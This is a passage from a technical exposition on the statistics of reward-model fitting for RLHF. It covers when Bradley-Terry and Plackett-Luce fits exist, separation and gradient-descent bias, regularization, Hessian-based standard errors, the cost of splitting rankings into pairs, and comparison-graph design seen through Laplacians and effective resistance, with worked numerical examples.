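To see why, note that the condition fails only if some group of options wins every comparison against the rest. The probability of this is the product of the winning probabilities p, and since p ≤ e^(−(1 − p)) ≤ e^(−p(1 − p)), it is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of p(1 − p) over the comparisons between the group and the rest. A large λ₂ makes S large for every possible group, and adding up the probabilities over all groups gives the bound. (The published proof has 1.5S in the exponent instead of S, which is wrong for a single comparison with p = 0.9. The argument with S still gives the stated bound for seven or more options. With four or fewer, the bound is at least 1 and so says nothing.)

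Comparing each pair of 100 evenly matched options once takes 4,950 comparisons, well above the roughly 1,800 that the condition requires. If the best option beats the worst 99% of the time, and we cautiously treat every pair as being as lopsided as that one, the condition requires about 46,000 comparisons, or ten per pair. Fewer may well be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

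When every pair is compared a fixed number of times, the odds of the best option against the worst can grow with the number of options d, as long as they grow more slowly than d/log d. If each pair is compared with probability q, the limit becomes dq/log d, which matches the best earlier result for such random designs. λ₂ depends only on compared pairs, so the data can include very unequal options if a chain of closer contests links them. Earlier error bounds often assumed a known limit on the scores, which guarantees that a fit exists. Bong and Rinaldo also prove an error bound without this limit, but it requires a condition that is generally stricter than the one for existence. They leave the gap between the two conditions as an open problem.

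Han and colleagues allow very uneven designs, where each pair has its own probability of entering the dataset. If the range of true scores stays bounded and d times the smallest of these probabilities grows faster than (log d)², a unique finite fit exists with probability approaching 1.

### Separation in many dimensions

A reward model's final layer may have thousands of features, and separation becomes easier as their number grows. Candès and Sur describe a result by Thomas Cover for labels that are fair coin flips independent of the features. Large datasets of this kind are almost surely separable if d/n, the ratio of features to labels, is above 1/2, and almost surely not if it is below. With 4,096 features, a linear reward would fit about 8,000 random labels perfectly.

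Real labels carry information, which makes separation more likely than it is with random labels. Candès and Sur compute the exact threshold for Gaussian features, which depends only on the strength of the signal. Their version without an intercept fits preference data, where a constant term would cancel. If the true margins have a standard deviation of 2, so that labelers pick the higher-scoring response about 78% of the time, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.35 features per comparison. A finite fit then needs around 2.9 comparisons per feature, instead of the 2 needed with random labels. The threshold falls to zero as the signal grows without limit, so cleaner labels make a finite fit less likely to exist even though they are more informative. Near-unanimous labels cause similar trouble in direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward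 model.

The change at the threshold is abrupt. In simulations with 4,000 observations and balanced labels unrelated to the features, Candès and Sur found that the fit existed in every run with d/n below 0.5. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian.

Features of real text are not so regular, and a large dataset does not guarantee a finite best fit. Suppose only three of a million comparisons involve a response with a table, and that response wins each time. The parameter for tables then separates the data by itself, whatever the other comparisons look like.

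A linear program can check for separation. It maximizes the sum of vᵀx over the comparisons, subject to vᵀx ≥ 0 for each comparison and every entry of v between −1 and 1. If the maximum is zero, the data are not separated, though flat directions may remain. Flat directions exist exactly when the matrix of feature differences has rank below d.

### Where gradient descent goes

Training on separated data doesn't crash. The loss falls, the parameters grow, and at some point the developer stops. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the parameters are heading. If some direction gives every comparison a positive margin, then after t steps

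θ(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵᵀx ≥ 1 for every comparison. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction: among all vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

This happens because the slope of the loss shrinks like e^(−m). Once all margins are large, the comparisons with the smallest margins contribute almost all of the gradient, and each step raises those margins most.

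Suppose there are two comparisons, with x = (2, 2) and x = (2, −1). The shortest vector that gives both a margin of at least 1 is ŵ = (0.5, 0). So θ₁ grows without limit while θ₂ stays bounded, and the weight on off-topic sentences shrinks to zero relative to the weight on correct steps. The limiting direction depends only on which comparisons the data contain, so repeating the first one a hundred times wouldn't change it.

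Convergence is very slow. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, θ₁ rises by only about 3.5. The loss falls roughly like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues note that the loss on held-out data can rise while the direction is still improving. This happens because each held-out comparison that the model gets wrong adds about its margin to the loss, and that margin keeps growing.

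Their proof requires a small enough step size, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same limiting direction for any constant step size. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) shows that when only part of the data is separable, the parameters diverge along one ray, while their projection onto the directions spanned by the remaining data converges to a finite optimum. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam, which is common in neural network training, can lead to a different direction.

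The ranking of responses depends only on the direction of θ, but its length also matters when the reward is weighed against something else. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and doubling every reward halves the relative weight of that penalty. With separated data, the length of θ depends mostly on when training stopped.

### What a penalty does

The usual remedy is to add (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, for some λ > 0. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so there is always exactly one finite minimizer. Along a flat direction of the original loss, only the penalty varies, so the minimizer has no component in that direction. Free scores therefore sum to zero without any constraint.

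Take one pair of options where the same one wins all n times. Let Δ be the gap between their scores, and minimize the total loss plus a penalty of Δ²/2:

n log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + Δ²/2.

Without the penalty, the best Δ is infinite. With the penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(1 + e^Δ) = n. Ten wins give Δ ≈ 1.6 and a fitted winning probability of 0.84. A thousand wins give Δ ≈ 5.2 and a probability of 0.995. Δ grows slightly more slowly than log n.

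The size of the gap depends on the penalty as much as on the wins. With a penalty ten times weaker, the same ten wins give Δ ≈ 3.4. If we minimize the average loss instead of the total and keep the penalty at Δ²/2, the gap is 0.40 after either ten or a thousand wins.

This is different when both options win sometimes. With 8 wins and 2 losses, the best gap without a penalty is log 4, or 1.39, and adding Δ²/2 to the total loss shrinks it to 0.90. With 800 wins and 200 losses, the penalized gap is 1.38, so the penalty hardly matters. As more data arrive at the same win rate, the penalized gap approaches 1.39, whereas with a perfect record it has no finite value to approach.

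Other remedies also set the scale by assumption. If we cap the gap at B, as in the bounded parameter sets of Zhu and colleagues, the fitted gap is B after ten wins or a thousand. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) studies a penalty based on the determinant of the Fisher information. For a single pair, this penalty is equivalent to giving each side an extra half win, so the gap after n wins is log(2n + 1), which is 3.0 for ten wins and 7.6 for a thousand. All of these methods rank the same option higher, but the size of the gap depends on the method.

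## How the Hessian is built from feature differences

A unique best fit can still be very uncertain. With 8 wins and 2 losses, the fitted gap between two options is 1.39. The same options could easily have produced 7 wins and 3 losses, which would give a gap of 0.85. How far the estimate moves when a few labels change depends on the curvature of the loss at its minimum.

### The formula for pairs

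The loss on one comparison is ℓ(m) with m = θᵀx, so by the chain rule its gradient is ℓ′(m) x = (σ(m) − 1) x. Differentiating again gives ℓ″(m) x xᵀ, where ℓ″(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Adding up all comparisons gives the Hessian of the total loss:

H(θ) = Σ σ(m_i)(1 − σ(m_i)) x_i x_iᵀ.

The Hessian of the average loss L is H/n. The total Hessian H is more convenient for standard errors because each independent comparison adds its own term.

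The outer product x xᵀ is a d × d matrix with x_a x_b in row a and column b. For the comparison between responses A and B, x = (2, 2), so every entry of x xᵀ is 4. The margin is 0.8, which gives a weight of 0.214, so every entry of H is 0.86. The eigenvalues of H are 1.71 along (1, 1) and 0 along the flat direction (1, −1).

Along a direction v, the curvature is

vᵀHv = Σ σ(m_i)(1 − σ(m_i)) (vᵀx_i)².

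Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of both x and m. The signs cancel in x xᵀ, and the weight stays the same because σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m). Zhu and colleagues start their derivation with a separate term for each label, and the two terms are equal. The curvature at a given θ therefore depends on which options people compared and on the size of the margins, but not on who won. The labels affect it only by changing the best-fit θ. Anyone with a rough guess of θ can compute H before collecting any labels.

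In other preference models, a pair's curvature depends on which option wins. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a pair whose scores differ by 1 has curvature 0.37 if the higher-scored option wins and 0.80 if it loses. Correcting the Bradley-Terry model for careless labelers can make the curvature negative. If each label is flipped with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε), the curvature becomes σ′(m) − σ′(m + ε), where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). With 5% flips, the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed, a pair whose scores differ by 2 has curvature 0.098 if the label agrees with the scores and −0.097 if it doesn't.

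Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study such flips as a way to protect labelers' privacy. Labelers randomize their answers so that nobody can be sure what they preferred. The paper's error bound for the ordinary likelihood requires the loss to stay strongly convex, so flips must be rare enough given the largest possible margin. They also design a different loss that removes this restriction.

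### Two causes of weak curvature

The curvature along v can be small because vᵀx is close to zero in every comparison, or because the margins are so large that the weights are nearly zero.

| Score difference | Chance that the higher-scored option wins | Curvature weight | Comparisons needed to match one at margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
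| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | about 750 |

These problems need different remedies. If no compared pair differs along v, the curvature along v is zero at every θ, and more labels on the same pairs don't help. The remedy is to compare new pairs that do differ along v. If the existing pairs already differ along v but the margins are large, more labels help, though slowly. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, separate the same two factors and give the analogy of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

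With very lopsided pairs, the curvature is roughly the number of upsets. If one option wins 99 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is 4.6 and the curvature along the gap is 100 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99. With 999 wins in 1,000 it is 0.999, so 900 more comparisons added almost nothing. (They did change the estimate, which rose to 6.9.)

A comparison with a small weight can still have a large effect on training. At m = −4, where the model is confidently wrong, the slope of the loss is −0.98, close to its steepest possible value. The curvature there is only 0.018, so the loss is almost a straight line.

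Large feature differences also tend to produce large margins, so the two factors can work against each other. For a reward with a single feature and θ = 1, a comparison with x = 1 contributes 0.20 to the Hessian, x = 2 contributes 0.42, x = 4 contributes 0.28, and x = 8 contributes 0.02.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies the same weight in a Kalman filter, an algorithm that corrects its estimate after every label and tracks the remaining uncertainty. Its reward model is nonlinear, so the difference between the two reward gradients replaces x. The paper concludes that comparisons with large margins change the parameters little or not at all. This depends on the noise variance the filter assumes. With a fixed variance, the correction vanishes even when the label contradicts a confident prediction, but with a variance of p(1 − p),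 the label's variance under the model itself, a surprising label still causes a large correction.

A limit on the margins gives a simple bound on the weights. If every feature vector has length at most L and θ has length at most B, no margin exceeds 2LB in size, so every weight is at least

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

Zhu et al. and Chowdhury et al. both use this bound in their proofs. Since no weight exceeds 1/4, the curvature in every direction lies between γn and n/4 times that of the coverage matrix Σ_D, the average of x xᵀ. The coverage matrix is much easier to work with because it doesn't depend on θ. But the ratio between the two limits grows quickly with the largest possible margin. It is 14 for a margin of 4 and about 5,500 for a margin of 10.

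### Fisher information and standard errors

To see how curvature limits accuracy, fix x = φ(A) − φ(B) whoever wins, and let p be the true probability that A wins. At the true parameters the gradient of the loss is (p − 1)x if A wins and px if B wins. Its average is zero, and its covariance is

[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] x xᵀ = p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

This equals the comparison's contribution to the Hessian. Summing it over independent comparisons gives the Fisher information H(θ*), where θ* is the true parameter vector.

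The total gradient g at θ* is usually not zero, because the labels are random. If the loss is close to quadratic between θ* and its minimum, the fitted parameters are about θ* − H⁻¹g. Since g has covariance H, the estimate has covariance H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹. The standard error along a unit vector v is √(vᵀH⁻¹v), which is 1/√λ if v is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ. Halving the standard error therefore requires four times the curvature.

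Shen and colleagues state that, in large samples, the estimate follows a normal distribution with this covariance. They add that under mild conditions on the prior, H⁻¹ also describes the uncertainty in a Bayesian analysis. In practice, one computes H at the fitted parameters because θ* is unknown. If two new responses have feature difference z, the standard error of their predicted reward difference is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

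These formulas assume independent labels and a correct model. If someone accidentally enters every comparison twice, the best fit doesn't change, but H doubles and the reported standard errors shrink by 29%, although no new evidence has arrived. The correct formula uses the actual covariance J of the total gradient:

covariance of the estimate ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹.

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. Duplicating the data doubles the gradient, so J is four times the original H. That factor of four cancels the two factors of 1/2 from the inverses, so the formula gives the correct standard error.

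According to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the main difficulties in RLHF are dependence, because developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones, and model error, because labelers differ. The survey argues that once we treat preference learning as a regression on feature differences, existing statistical tools can supply confidence intervals for reward differences and rankings.

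Differences between labelers also reduce the information about the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes these differences with additional parameters γ (unrelated to the bound above) and estimates them together with θ. The information about θ falls from I_θθ to

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ,

where the subscripts mark the blocks of the joint information matrix. Suppose there is one parameter of each kind, with I_θθ = 4, I_θγ = 2 and I_γγ = 2. If γ is known, the standard error of θ is 0.50. If we have to estimate γ, the information falls to 4 − 2 = 2 and the standard error rises to 0.71. Nothing is lost when I_θγ is zero, because then errors in γ don't affect the estimate of θ.

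### An example with quality and length

Suppose a reward has two features, quality and length, and θ = 0, so that labelers choose at random and every weight is 1/4. A developer collects 100 comparisons in which one response is one unit better and also one unit longer than the other, so x = (1, 1). The Hessian is

H = 100 × ¼ × [1 1; 1 1] = [25 25; 25 25],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 50 along (1, 1)/√2 and 0 along (1, −1)/√2. The labels can reveal whether people like responses that are both better and longer, but not which of the two features they care about.

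The developer then adds four comparisons in which one response is better but shorter, so x = (1, −1). Together they add [1 −1; −1 1] to the Hessian, which becomes [26 24; 24 26], with eigenvalues 50 and 2. The standard errors are 1/√50 = 0.14 along (1, 1)/√2 and 1/√2 = 0.71 along (1, −1)/√2.

The inverse Hessian is H⁻¹ = [0.26 −0.24; −0.24 0.26], so each parameter has a standard error of 0.51. The errors have a correlation of −0.92, so if the fit puts the quality parameter too high, it will usually put the length parameter too low by about the same amount. The standard error is only 0.2 for the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but 1.0 for the difference θ₁ − θ₂. A table of separate standard errors for the two parameters would not show that the data determine their sum more precisely than their difference.

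If the fitted margin is zero, the 95% interval for the winning probability runs from 0.40 to 0.60 for a response that is both better and longer, and from 0.12 to 0.88 for one that is better but shorter. Another 100 comparisons of the first kind would raise the larger eigenvalue to 100 but leave the smaller at 2, so the larger standard error would stay at 0.71. Adding 96 comparisons of the second kind instead would bring both standard errors to 0.14.

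The normal approximation is rough with only four comparisons in a direction. All four labels have a one-in-eight chance of agreeing on whether the better but shorter response wins. If they do, the data are separated along (1, −1) or its opposite, and no finite best fit exists.

Large margins reduce curvature. If the true parameters θ are (2, 2), the pairs with x = (1, 1) have margins of size 4, and their weight is 0.018 instead of 0.25. The eigenvalue along (1, 1) falls from 50 to 3.5. The four other pairs still have margin 0, so the eigenvalue along (1, −1) stays at 2. The 100 comparisons along (1, 1) therefore provide less than twice as much curvature as the four along (1, −1).

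### The Hessian of a ranking

Along a line in direction v, the curvature of each Plackett-Luce stage is the variance of vᵀφ_k under the softmax probabilities of the remaining options. A variance that has this form for every v comes from a covariance matrix, so the Hessian for one ranking is

H = Σ_j Σ_k p_jk (φ_k − φ̄_j)(φ_k − φ̄_j)ᵀ.

The outer sum runs over the stages and the inner sum over the options that remain at stage j. Here p_jk is the probability of choosing option k at that stage, and φ̄_j is the average feature vector weighted by these probabilities.

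The formula contains averages, but feature differences determine it too. A variance equals half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, and two draws from the softmax pick options k and l, in either order, with probability 2 p_jk p_jl. So

H = Σ_j Σ_(k<l) p_jk p_jl (φ_k − φ_l)(φ_k − φ_l)ᵀ.

Each remaining pair enters with the product of its two choice probabilities.

With scores 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5 for A, B and C, the first-stage weights are 0.161 for the pair A and B, 0.080 for A and C, and 0.036 for B and C. If the labeler ranks A first, only B and C remain, and the second stage adds 0.222 to their weight. If the labeler ranks C first, the second stage instead adds 0.214 to the weight of A and B.

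The Hessian of a full ranking therefore depends on the labeler's order, because the order decides which options remain at the later stages. When the labeler names only the best option, there are no later stages, so the Hessian does not depend on the label, just as with pairs. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, needed an extra step in their proof because one of the likelihoods they study has a random Hessian. To get the Fisher information of a ranking, we average its Hessian over the possible orders at the true parameters.

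### Why splitting a ranking into pairs works

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs. These pairs are not independent, because if A beat B and B beat C, then A must have beaten C. It is not obvious that fitting them as if they were independent should find the right parameters.

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) states that under the Plackett-Luce model, A ranks above B with the Bradley-Terry probability, however many other options the ranking contains. Each pair's gradient therefore averages to zero at the true parameters. Dependence between the pairs changes how much the total gradient varies but not its average.

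The choice of pairs can bias the fit, though. In the three-response example, the true odds of A over B are 2.23 to 1, but they are only 1.88 to 1 among rankings in which A and B are adjacent, because some options land in the middle more often than others. A fit that uses only adjacent pairs is therefore biased, and more data won't remove the bias. Using all pairs avoids the problem, and so does comparing the option in a fixed position with everything below it.

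### What splitting costs

An example with three equally good responses shows how much precision the split loses. Each response has its own score parameter, and v is any direction of length 1 whose entries sum to zero. We restrict v this way because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the model's probabilities.

At the first stage of a full ranking, each response has probability 1/3, so the variance of the entries of v is 1/3. At the second stage two responses remain, and the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between their entries. That squared difference averages 1 over the three possible pairs, so the second stage adds 1/4. The information is

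1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12 per ranking,

and the variance of the estimate from n rankings is 12/(7n). One randomly chosen pair has information 1/4, so a ranking of three is worth 2.3 independent pairs, not three.

The split loss adds three pairs, so its curvature is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. If the pairs were independent, its variance would be 4/3 per ranking. To get the real variance, we need the gradient. Each pair contributes 1/2 in size, which gives a total of −1 for the response ranked first, 0 for the middle one and 1 for the last. The variance of this gradient along v is 1, not 3/4, because the pairs in a ranking tend to push in the same direction. The sandwich formula gives

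1 / (3/4)² = 16/9.

Splitting therefore raises the variance by less than 4%, from 12/7 to 16/9. The reported uncertainty is a bigger problem, because a standard program that treats the three pairs as independent gives a variance of only 4/3. Its 95% intervals then contain the true value only about 91% of the time.

For K equally good options, the same calculation gives a variance of (K − 1)/(K − h) for the full fit, where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and 4(K + 1)/(3K) for the split fit. Treating the pairs in the split fit as independent gives 4/K instead.

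| Options per ranking | Variance of full fit | Variance of split fit | Variance reported if pairs count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 0.44 |

Splitting a ranking of nine options into 36 pairs raises the variance of the estimates by 14% compared with fitting the whole ranking. If the pairs are treated as independent, the reported variance is less than a third of the true variance, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 72% of the time. The full ranking carries about as much information as 12 independent pairs. Naming only the best of four options, as the labelers in Ziegler et al. did, gives as much information as 1.5 independent pairs, while ranking all four gives as much as 3.8.

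### Zhu, Jordan and Jiao on rankings and split pairs

Zhu and colleagues treat the general case, with any linear reward and unequal scores. They prove that both estimates approach a normal distribution around the true parameters, with covariance I⁻¹/n for the full likelihood and a sandwich for the split one, where I is the information per ranking. By a classical result, an estimate of the second type cannot have a smaller asymptotic variance than maximum likelihood. (The printed formula for I omits a factor of 1/2 that appears in their Hessian, so it counts each pair twice. For three equal responses it would give 7/6 instead of 7/12.)

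They also prove bounds that hold for a finite number of rankings, and these seem to favour splitting. The bounds measure error by the coverage matrix, averaged here over all pairs in each ranking, which amounts to the typical error in the reward differences between compared responses. With d features, n rankings and a small allowed failure probability δ, the main term for the split fit is proportional to

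√((d + log(1/δ)) / n) / γ.

The full fit has an additional factor of K², which is 81 for nine responses, and γ is also smaller. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of the full fit is loose, and the equal-score case, where the variance falls as K grows, supports this. The K² arises because the proof uses a lower bound on the full likelihood's curvature that does not grow with K. For the split loss, the proven curvature grows with the number of pairs and cancels the growth in the gradient.

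(The printed proof for the full fit also bounds the length of a vector by a quantity that doesn't depend on n, although the vector has an entry for every pair in the data. Using the matrix from their pairwise proof, which has rank at most d, fixes this step and gives the same K².)

Zhu and colleagues simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine options, drawing three-dimensional features and parameters from a Gaussian distribution. Both estimates converged, and the full fit had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew. Its advantage was larger for nine options than for four, as in the table. But these rankings followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly. If real labelers order the top responses carefully and the rest carelessly, the full likelihood may no longer be more accurate.

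Han and Xu prove consistency and asymptotic normality for full and split fits when rankings have different lengths and some options appear much more often than others. They also find that when labelers judge options in larger sets, the same two options may keep appearing together, and the errors in their estimated scores can then remain correlated as the data grow. Pairwise data mostly lack this complication.

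### How much each ranking should count

Dependence between pairs also affects how to weight rankings of different lengths. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that without reweighting, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they produce more pairs. With the averaging that InstructGPT's developers used, a ranking of nine responses counts only as much as a ranking of four.

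Averaging the pairs within each ranking overcorrects. Suppose all responses are about equally good and their features are independent draws from one distribution. A ranking of nine responses then contains 3.2 times as much information about θ as a ranking of four, but summing the pairs gives it six times the weight, and averaging them gives it the same weight. For the split loss, a weighting of three to one gives the estimate with the smallest variance. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood needs no adjustment because it already weights each stage correctly.

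The overfitting that the developers saw when they shuffled the pairs has a different cause. In a linear model, shuffling changes neither the total loss nor its minimum, but a neural network trains on the same responses repeatedly, even in a single epoch, if their pairs are scattered. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that each response in a ranking of K can then be used in K − 1 separate updates, which is eight for a ranking of nine, and that the reward model tended to overfit as soon as data repeated. Keeping the pairs together also saves compute, because nine responses need only nine passes through the network instead of one for each of the 36 pairs.

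## Coverage as connectivity, when every option has its own score

When every option has its own score, the feature difference x = e_i − e_j records only which two options were compared and which one won. The Hessian does not depend on the winner, so the curvature depends only on how often each pair was compared and how far apart their scores are. We can draw the data as a comparison graph, with a node for each option and an edge between each pair that labelers compared.

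### The Hessian as a Laplacian

The outer product x xᵀ has a 1 in the diagonal positions of i and j, a −1 in the two positions where their rows and columns cross, and zeros elsewhere. Suppose labelers compared i and j n_ij times, and let w_ij = n_ij σ(r_i − r_j)(1 − σ(r_i − r_j)). Adding up all the comparisons gives

H_ii = Σ_j w_ij, and H_ij = −w_ij for i ≠ j.

A matrix of this form is the Laplacian of a graph with edge weights w_ij. The curvature along a direction v is

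vᵀHv = Σ_(i<j) w_ij (v_i − v_j)².

This is zero only if v has the same value at both ends of every edge, so H has one zero eigenvalue for each separate piece of the graph. If the graph is connected, the only flat direction is adding the same constant to every score. A finite best fit also requires Ford's condition. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the smallest curvature in any direction whose entries sum to zero. Graph theorists call it the algebraic connectivity.

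Suppose labelers compare A with B eight times and B with C four times, and all three are equally good. The edge weights are 2 and 1, so

H = [2 −2 0; −2 3 −1; 0 −1 1],

with eigenvalues 0, 1.27 and 4.73. The direction with curvature 1.27 mostly moves C relative to the other two. Without the four comparisons between B and C, λ₂ would be zero.

### Why the variance is a resistance

Because the scores are determined only up to a common constant, H has no ordinary inverse, but we can invert it on vectors whose entries sum to zero. This pseudo-inverse, H⁺, is approximately the covariance of the estimate. The variance of the estimated difference between r_i and r_j is therefore about zᵀH⁺z, where z = e_i − e_j.

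The same expression appears in the theory of electrical circuits. Suppose each edge kl is a wire with conductance w_kl (resistance 1/w_kl), and one unit of current enters the network at i and leaves at j. If v is the vector of node voltages, the current from k to l is w_kl(v_k − v_l) by Ohm's law. By Kirchhoff's law, the net current leaving each node through the wires equals the current entering it from outside. Together these equations are Hv = z, where z = e_i − e_j, so we can take v = H⁺z, and the voltage drop from i to j is zᵀH⁺z. Because the current is one unit, this drop equals the effective resistance R_ij, the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network between i and j.

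The rules for combining resistors also describe how the variances of estimates combine. In the example, A and C are linked only through B, so the estimated gap between them is the sum of two independent estimates. Their variances add, like resistors in series, to give 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. Four direct comparisons of A with C would give a second independent estimate of the gap, with variance 1. The best weighted average of the two has precision 1/1.5 + 1 = 1.67, and so variance 0.6, like resistors in parallel. By Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, which Han and colleagues prove in this setting, adding conductance anywhere never raises an effective resistance. So at given scores, extra comparisons between any two options never increase the approximate variance for any pair.

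### Ten options and 360 comparisons

Suppose a developer collects 360 comparisons among ten equally good options. Each comparison has weight 1/4. If the options form a chain and labelers compare only neighbours, each of the nine pairs gets 40 comparisons, which gives it a conductance of 10 and a resistance of 0.1. The two ends are nine steps apart, so the variance of their estimated difference is 0.9. In a star, labelers compare one central option with each of the others 40 times. Any two outer options are two steps apart, so the variance of their estimated difference is 0.2.

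If labelers compare all 45 pairs eight times each, every edge has a conductance of 2. Any two options have one direct link and eight routes through a third option. Each of these routes has a conductance of 1, and by symmetry no current flows between these third options. The total conductance is 2 + 8 = 10, so the variance of the estimated score difference is 0.1. Four fifths of the precision comes from comparisons with other options.

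| Design | λ₂ of H | Largest variance of a difference | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 1.28 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Ring | 3.44 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Star | 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| All pairs | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In "two groups of five", labelers compare every pair within each group and one pair across the groups, about 17 times each. The cross-group pair accounts for more than half of the largest variance. The chain has a similar λ₂, but its largest variance is more than twice as large, so λ₂ is only a rough guide to the error for a particular pair. In general, the largest resistance is at most 2/λ₂.

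When the options are equally good, no design with 360 comparisons has an average variance below 0.1. Each comparison adds 2 × 1/4 to the sum of the eigenvalues, so the sum is always 180. The average variance is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the nine nonzero eigenvalues, which is smallest when all nine are equal.

### Bounds for any method of estimation

These variances assume a nearly quadratic loss and a maximum-likelihood fit. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves bounds on the minimax error, the error of the best possible method on the scores that are hardest for it. The bounds hold for both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, assuming that the graph is connected, the labels are independent, and no true score exceeds a known limit B in absolute value.

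The first measure of error is the squared error in the score difference, averaged over the comparisons in the data. With d options and n comparisons, the minimax error is of order d/n for every connected graph, and maximum likelihood within the limit B achieves that order. For equally good options, the normal approximation gives 4(d − 1)/n. In the example this is 0.1 for all five designs, including the chain, where the score difference between each pair of neighbours has variance 0.1. The shape of the graph affects only how accurate the estimates are for pairs that labelers compared rarely or never.

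The total squared error of the scores depends strongly on the shape of the comparison graph. Once n is large enough, the minimax error is at least of order d²/n for any graph and at most of order d/(nλ₂), where λ₂ is now an eigenvalue of the coverage matrix Σ_D. The nonzero eigenvalues of Σ_D sum to 2, so λ₂ is at most 2/(d − 1). Graphs within a constant factor of this limit achieve the best possible rate, d²/n. They include the star, the graph of all pairs, and expanders, which are sparse graphs with no weakly linked group. For chains, rings and two groups joined by one pair, λ₂ shrinks like 1/d³, and the error is between order d³/n and order d⁴/n. To reach the same error with twice as many options therefore takes about four times as many comparisons with a good design and at least eight times as many with a chain.

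Expanders are useful when comparisons are scarce. Comparing each pair of 1,000 options once takes 499,500 comparisons, while an expander in which each option is compared with ten others needs only 5,000.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that the exact rate is the trace of the pseudo-inverse of Σ_D, divided by n. This trace is proportional to d times the average effective resistance over all pairs, so the conjectured rate depends on an average rather than on the single weakest direction. For chains it is d³/n. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* proves stronger lower bounds that confirm one side of the conjecture. These bounds also show that a square grid is not optimal, a question Shah and colleagues left open. The trace for a grid grows like d² log d, which is slightly worse than for the best designs.

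Shah and colleagues also tested the effect of the graph's shape in three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five graphs. Comparing all pairs gave the smallest error and the chain gave the largest, as the theory predicts, although these judgments may not follow the model exactly.

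### When the scores are far apart

The constants in these bounds get worse as B grows, and Bong and Rinaldo consider a fixed limit unrealistic for large pools such as the players of an online game. Wide score gaps can even change which comparison design is more precise. For example, with 120 comparisons among options scored 0, 3 and 6, the variance of the estimated difference between the top and bottom scores is 1.00 if labelers compare all three pairs equally often, but 0.74 if they compare only neighbours. Comparing all pairs is less precise here because the 40 comparisons between top and bottom have almost no curvature weight. If the three scores are equal, the variance for the same two options is 0.07 with all pairs and 0.13 with only neighbours.

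A star depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry model being right. Its outer options never meet, so we can compare two of them only by how often each beats the centre. Under the model behind Kemeny ranking, the better option wins with the same probability in every pair. Two options that are both better than the centre therefore beat it equally often, and we can't tell which of them is better however much data we collect. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that for this model, and for broader ones that assume little more than an order, a connected graph is not enough for consistent estimation. The problem arises whenever a large share of the options never meet one another.

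### A bound for each pair

A small total error can hide a large error in one score, and someone choosing between two options cares about that pair. In October 2026, Han and colleagues proved a bound for every pair at once:

|error in r_i − r_j| ≤ C [ √(e^κ R_ij log d) + e^κ (log d)² / λ₂ ].

Here κ is the gap between the highest and lowest true scores, C is a constant that doesn't depend on the data, and R_ij and λ₂ are computed from H at the true scores. The theorem assumes that κ stays bounded as d grows, that the outcomes are independent given the comparisons, and that λ₂ grows faster than (log d)². Then, for large enough d, there is a probability of at least 1 − 1/d² that a unique finite fit exists and the bound holds for all pairs at once.

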